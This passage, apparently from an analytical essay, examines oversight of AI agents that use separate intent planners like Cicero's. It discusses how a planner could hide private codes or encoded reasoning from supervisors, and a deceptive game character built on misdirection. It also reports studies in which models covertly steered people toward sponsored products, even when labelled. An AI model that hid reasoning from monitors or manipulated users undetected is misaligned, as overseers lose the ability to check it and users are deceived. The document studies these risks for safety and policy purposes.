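Much of this advantage exists because Cicero's planner is a search program. Its developers could inspect the expected score of each move it considered and work out why it preferred one to another. If a large language model picks the intent, the log still contains what the speaker received, but the reason for the choice may not be recorded anywhere. For example, the intent "Ask when the lease ends" could be small talk or the first step in pressuring a tenant who has to move soon. Reading the planner's chain of thought might show which it is, but the supervisor would then be relying on written reasoning again.

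A fixed list of intents limits how much such a planner can hide. A choice among 20 intents carries at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, which leaves little room for secret instructions, while a 50-word note in free text can carry hundreds of bits. If the planner and speaker train together, ordinary phrases in those notes could acquire private meanings, as captions did in the picture game that Lazaridou and colleagues studied. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* also cites a case in which penalising particular strings led a model to encode its reasoning. Using a frozen speaker from a different developer should make a private code harder to establish, but the pair would be less capable.

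A readable intent can still be based on false information. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) describes a character for a text-based game that works out what the player wants and then replaces this with a false motivation. A later stage writes advice that would help someone who had that motivation. The character used misdirection rather than fabrication 95.8% of the time. A supervisor who read only the input to the last stage would see a sensible reply to an ordinary player, and would have to compare it with the original profile to discover the deception.

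When the planner is a language model, an external intent therefore solves only part of the problem, because it reliably records the instructions but not the purpose behind them. For a narrow job such as booking restaurant tables, the instructions may be all a supervisor needs. They are much less adequate for an agent that negotiates with the same person for weeks, because each step can look harmless on its own.

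### Control for whoever sets the goal

Logs and banned intents help only if the agent's operator wants it to behave well. In the supplement to their article on Cicero, Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that a conversational agent may learn to nudge people towards an objective. They cite teaching somebody a new skill as a good use and defrauding somebody of money as a bad one. They write that Cicero's scope for manipulation was limited to plans in a board game, and they call for more research on safeguards before anyone deploys the technology in the real world.

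The same method can be used to teach or to defraud, because the planner searches for intents that score well and the operator sets the scoring. Zhang and colleagues rewarded their planner when a resident agreed to evacuate from a wildfire. A dishonest lender could reward an agent in the same way for each customer who agreed to a ruinous loan.

Starace and colleagues propose a four-level scale, modelled on the safety levels for biological laboratories, for the risks of research on deceptive AI. They put Cicero at level 2. They argue that Cicero would need substantial rebuilding for any other use, but that its method could transfer to social engineering, which is tricking people into giving up information or access.

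By 2026, a fraudster hardly needs Cicero's method to manipulate people. Sabour and colleagues did so with only a language model given a hidden aim. Separate planners also gave GPT-5.5 no advantage in Ma and colleagues' simulated donation task.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in a realistic commercial setting. The 2,012 participants chose an e-book using either a search engine or a conversation with one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. People who used the search engine picked a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. People who talked to the persuasive models picked one 61.2% of the time, and most participants did not notice any steering.

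Planned intents probably add little risk when the goal is a single purchase. They could add more in long campaigns, where a planner can learn from thousands of outcomes which approach works on which kind of person. The safety benefits depend on an operator choosing to keep the log and act on it.

### What disclosure covers

One safeguard the Cicero supplement mentions is requiring disclosure of bots in commercial and political uses. California's bot law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act also bans systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. But Starace and colleagues point out that it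 exempts research and development before a product reaches the market.

An agent's intents may not cover disclosing that it is an AI. Cicero's planner could not choose to disclose that Cicero was a program, because its intents contained only moves. A developer who wants reliable disclosure can bypass the planner and use a fixed rule to answer whenever somebody asks. In June 2026 AISI published RealityTest, a benchmark that checks whether AI systems disclose their identity when asked, in text and speech and in five languages.

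Knowing that the speaker is an AI doesn't tell a customer what it is trying to achieve. Salvi and colleagues found that explicit "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the models' influence. When they instructed a model to conceal its aim, fewer than 10% of participants detected the persuasion.

An auditor with access to the system has a better chance of detecting bias than the customer does. The planner's reward and list of intents exist outside the conversation, so the auditor can discover that the planner is rewarded for every sponsored book without having to infer the bias from the agent's wording. A prompt instructing a single model to promote those books would be equally strong evidence. The intent log also records what the agent tried with each customer, which could help the auditor find the people it had steered.
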